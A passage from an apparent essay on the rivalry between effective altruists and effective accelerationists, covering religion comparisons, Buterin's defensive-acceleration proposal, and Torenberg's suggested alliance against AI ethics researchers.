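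May answered yes to the first two, partly because many effective altruists think we may be living in a computer simulation. He admitted the third was the hardest to satisfy, but compared the pledge to give away 10% of income to a Christian tithe. He concluded that policymakers should listen to these believers as they listen to Quakers on war or Catholics on medical ethics. Such people may have useful things to say, but others should know where their views come from and needn't treat them as neutral experts.

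The simulation is a poor example because someone can give to malaria charities without wondering whether the universe is a computer program. More seriously, May applied the test only to effective altruists. Effective accelerationists also have views about the fate of the cosmos, so they would do about as well on the first two questions. A legislator who followed May's advice might discount a longtermist's warning as religious and accept an accelerationist's optimism as ordinary business expertise. Besides, anyone can test whether a particular AI model will help someone make a dangerous virus, whatever they believe about the end of the world.

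The comparison returned to the news after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's San Francisco home in April 2026. Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man who had called himself an "AI safetyist" and feared that AI would cause human extinction. His parents and lawyer said he had a history of mental illness. Yudkowsky condemned the attack and said that "only law can prevent extinction". Andreessen blamed "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" for their followers' violence.

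Religion News Service opened its May article on Torres's theory with the attack. Andreessen had called only his opponents a cult, but Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard, told the news service that both sides were like "sects or denominations". He said each was so confident in its view of AI that it thought this view "justifies almost anything". Yudkowsky's response counts against that, because he rejected violence against the people trying to build superintelligent AI even though he believes it will kill everyone.

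### Replies from the two movements

Direct replies to the comparison are hard to find. Brennan, who had already written a long criticism of the TESCREAL label, told Religion News Service that it was dishonest to group Andreessen with rationalists. But Brennan also conceded part of Torres's case. "The thing Lutherans hate the most is a different kind of Lutheran," they said, and many rationalists and effective altruists dislike Andreessen because "we have very similar views in a lot of ways".

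Brennan's two claims are consistent, since people who share most of their assumptions may still disagree about whether a machine will kill everyone. That disagreement also divides effective altruists. Brennan described parties in the San Francisco area where half the guests think the other half, some of whom work at Anthropic, are "driving humanity extinct".

Verdon discussed the likeness on the Lex Fridman Podcast a month after White's essay, though he was answering a question from Fridman rather than responding to White or Torres. Fridman asked what had gone wrong with effective altruism that might also go wrong with effective accelerationism. Verdon replied that effective altruists had formed organisations, moved money through them and gained real power, which sometimes corrupts people. He said accelerationists assume that everyone acts in their own interest and so want competition to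 keep everyone in check.

Verdon did not name anything that might go wrong with his own movement. Competition can restrain a company because customers can leave it for a rival. It is less clear how competition would stop a few rich investors from becoming a movement's best-known voices and using its ideas to defend their investments, as White says happened.

Other defences of effective altruism don't answer the comparison. In a humorous list of contradictory attacks on the movement, Scott Alexander said that socialists accuse it of worshipping money and Silicon Valley accuses it of communism. But contradictory critics can each be right about different members. *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur Belongs Inside AI Safety* (2026), a post on the effective altruists' discussion site, challenges the cynicism about AI safety in a later book by Doctorow, but not his claim that the two movements are alike.

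Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours came close to agreeing with Torres in a mid-2024 interview, *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*. He was irritated that podcast hosts had called effective altruists enemies of technology. He said that nearly everyone in the dispute wants the same useful inventions eventually and that they disagree only about whether the order matters, a debate he called "such a narrow one". For example, if invention A makes invention B safe, perhaps people should finish A first.

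Buterin added that in 2020 the people who would later join the two sides were "totally on the same team". They united to defend Scott Alexander when The New York Times was going to publish his real name, and they saw left-wing critics as the opponents of technology.

Then he argued that the debate is deep. Enforcing a pause on AI, he said, would probably require something close to a global government, strong enough to stop companies from making trillions of dollars. Once it existed, other people would try to take it over and use it to ban other things, such as genetic engineering to make humans more intelligent. Wiblin answered that both sides would at least regard this as an unwanted side effect. That is true, but their agreement doesn't make it less likely.

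### Defensive acceleration

Buterin had already proposed a middle position in *My techno-optimism*, published on 27 November 2023, the same day as Doctorow's post. He called it "d/acc". The "d" stands for "defensive", and also for "decentralized", "democratic" and "differential". He argues that people should develop most technology quickly but give priority to inventions that make it easier to defend than to attack. He thinks freedom survives best where attack is difficult, as in Switzerland, whose mountains helped protect it from the Nazis.

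Buterin divides defence into four kinds:

- protection from large physical threats, including homes and villages that can produce their own electricity and food if a war cuts off supplies
- protection from small physical threats, chiefly diseases
- protection from clearly hostile information, such as hacking and fraud
- protection from information whose hostility people dispute, such as possible misinformation

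Buterin explained the second kind to Wiblin by imagining a plague that kills 45% of its victims, each of whom infects 18 other people. In the fifth round of infection, a single original case would lead to about 1.9 million new ones. If better air filters halved the number each person infects, the fifth round would bring about 59,000. The plague would still spread, but doctors would have more time. He also wants wastewater tests that would find the disease early and vaccines that would reach people within a month. These measures don't require anyone to obey a lockdown.

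Buterin took something from each movement. Effective altruists had already written about "differential technology development", the idea of speeding up protective inventions and slowing dangerous ones. He shares accelerationists' belief that delay is harmful and their distrust of central control, and Unchained quotes him calling d/acc "a subspecies of e/acc". He assumes that most people on both sides fear both chaos and tyranny, and differ mainly in which they fear more. Wiblin, for example, said that his greatest worry was an AI escaping human control, but that AI helping a tyrant was not far behind.

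Buterin's idea is most convincing for diseases and least convincing for advanced AI. An air filter can't be used to spread disease, but an AI that finds weaknesses in software is as useful to a thief as to the company that wants to repair them. Buterin wrote that his four kinds of defence did "not yet address the big elephant in the room: superintelligent AI". In many of his examples, people would also have time to respond after something went wrong, which they might not have with a superintelligent AI.

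He was clearer about what he didn't want. In nine small Twitter polls, he asked people whether they would rather let one organisation control advanced AI with a ten-year lead or delay it by ten years for everyone. A majority chose the delay every time. Twitter users who answer such polls are not typical voters, but the results offer accelerationists little support.

In January 2025 Buterin went further. ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc: one year later"* (2025) reports that he wanted to make the users, suppliers and developers of AI legally liable for harm. He also proposed a way to impose a worldwide "soft pause" that could cut available computing power by 90% to 99%. An accelerationist might accept liability, because it leaves most decisions to companies and courts. The pause is much closer to what longtermists want, and it would need a good deal of the international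 authority that Buterin had warned Wiblin about.

Many readers liked the compromise. 80,000 Hours said that both camps had found Buterin's original essay basically reasonable. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, praised him for combining ideas "often thought to be in tension". *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* (2025), a sympathetic post on LessWrong, questioned whether a shared culture would be enough in practice to keep builders to Buterin's standards. A start-up would have to turn down work on an offensive weapon even if it could earn more from that than from an air filter.

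The quarrel continued after the compromise. When Buterin debated Verdon, the best-known accelerationist, in March 2026, the summary of a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* presented e/acc and d/acc as "two competing visions", although Buterin had described d/acc as a kind of accelerationism.

Jason Crawford, who writes about technological progress, offered another alternative in his blog post *Neither EA nor e/acc is what we need to build the future*. He thinks both movements hope for an abundant future, but he finds effective altruists too preoccupied with disaster and sees little in e/acc beyond "memes and vibes". He argues that safety is "a part of progress", something that engineers and good institutions achieve. Aviation supports his argument, since far fewer people would fly if airliners still crashed as often as they did in the 1930s. But engineers could learn from early crashes,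 which killed dozens of people at a time, whereas longtermists fear a first accident that would leave nobody to learn from it.

### An alliance against AI ethics

Erik Torenberg, the founder of a podcast company, wanted the movements to join forces. In *Reconciling Effective Altruism and E/acc*, written in the spring of 2024, he said that they agree on "almost everything", including self-driving cars, nuclear power and longer lives. He admitted that he was speculating outside his expertise.

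Torenberg saw two real differences, over AI safety and over party politics. He thought effective altruists were in practice a Democratic movement, and that e/acc let people in technology sound right-wing without supporting Trump. Surveys of effective altruists support the first claim, at least as a description of how members lean, but the second is less certain. Verdon told Fridman that polls of accelerationists had found them "pretty balanced" between left and right, though he gave no figures.

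Torenberg thought the movements should unite against people in AI ethics, who worry about inequality, hate speech and misinformation. He feared that regulators sympathised with these concerns and would use them to "strangle" AI. In his version of the Baptists and bootleggers, effective altruists are the Baptists, whose sincere warnings help AI ethics researchers, the bootleggers, get the rules they want. The analogy fits the researchers poorly, because bootleggers profit from a ban by selling what it prohibits, while a rule against biased software would give most of the researchers nothing to sell.

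Torenberg's map of the debate is almost the same as Torres's, with effective altruists and accelerationists close together and AI ethicists far away, although Torenberg wants to defeat the ethicists Torres wants to defend. A critic's description of two movements is more believable when someone who likes them both agrees with it. But Torenberg got this result partly by leaving out the people who want to stop building advanced AI, who disagree with accelerationists most. He offered his alliance only to those who think researchers can make AI safe without a pause, such as employees of OpenAI and Anthropic.

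Torenberg suggested that the allies "agree on 95% publicly" and "disagree on the 5% privately". The 5% included how best to keep advanced AI under human control, a question that could affect everyone. Under his plan, effective altruists and accelerationists would have settled it among themselves while presenting a united front to legislators. The plan is much closer to Hao's claim about control than anything in either movement's stated programme, but neither movement adopted it. Two years later, campaign networks close to the two sides were publicly fighting each other over AI regulation.
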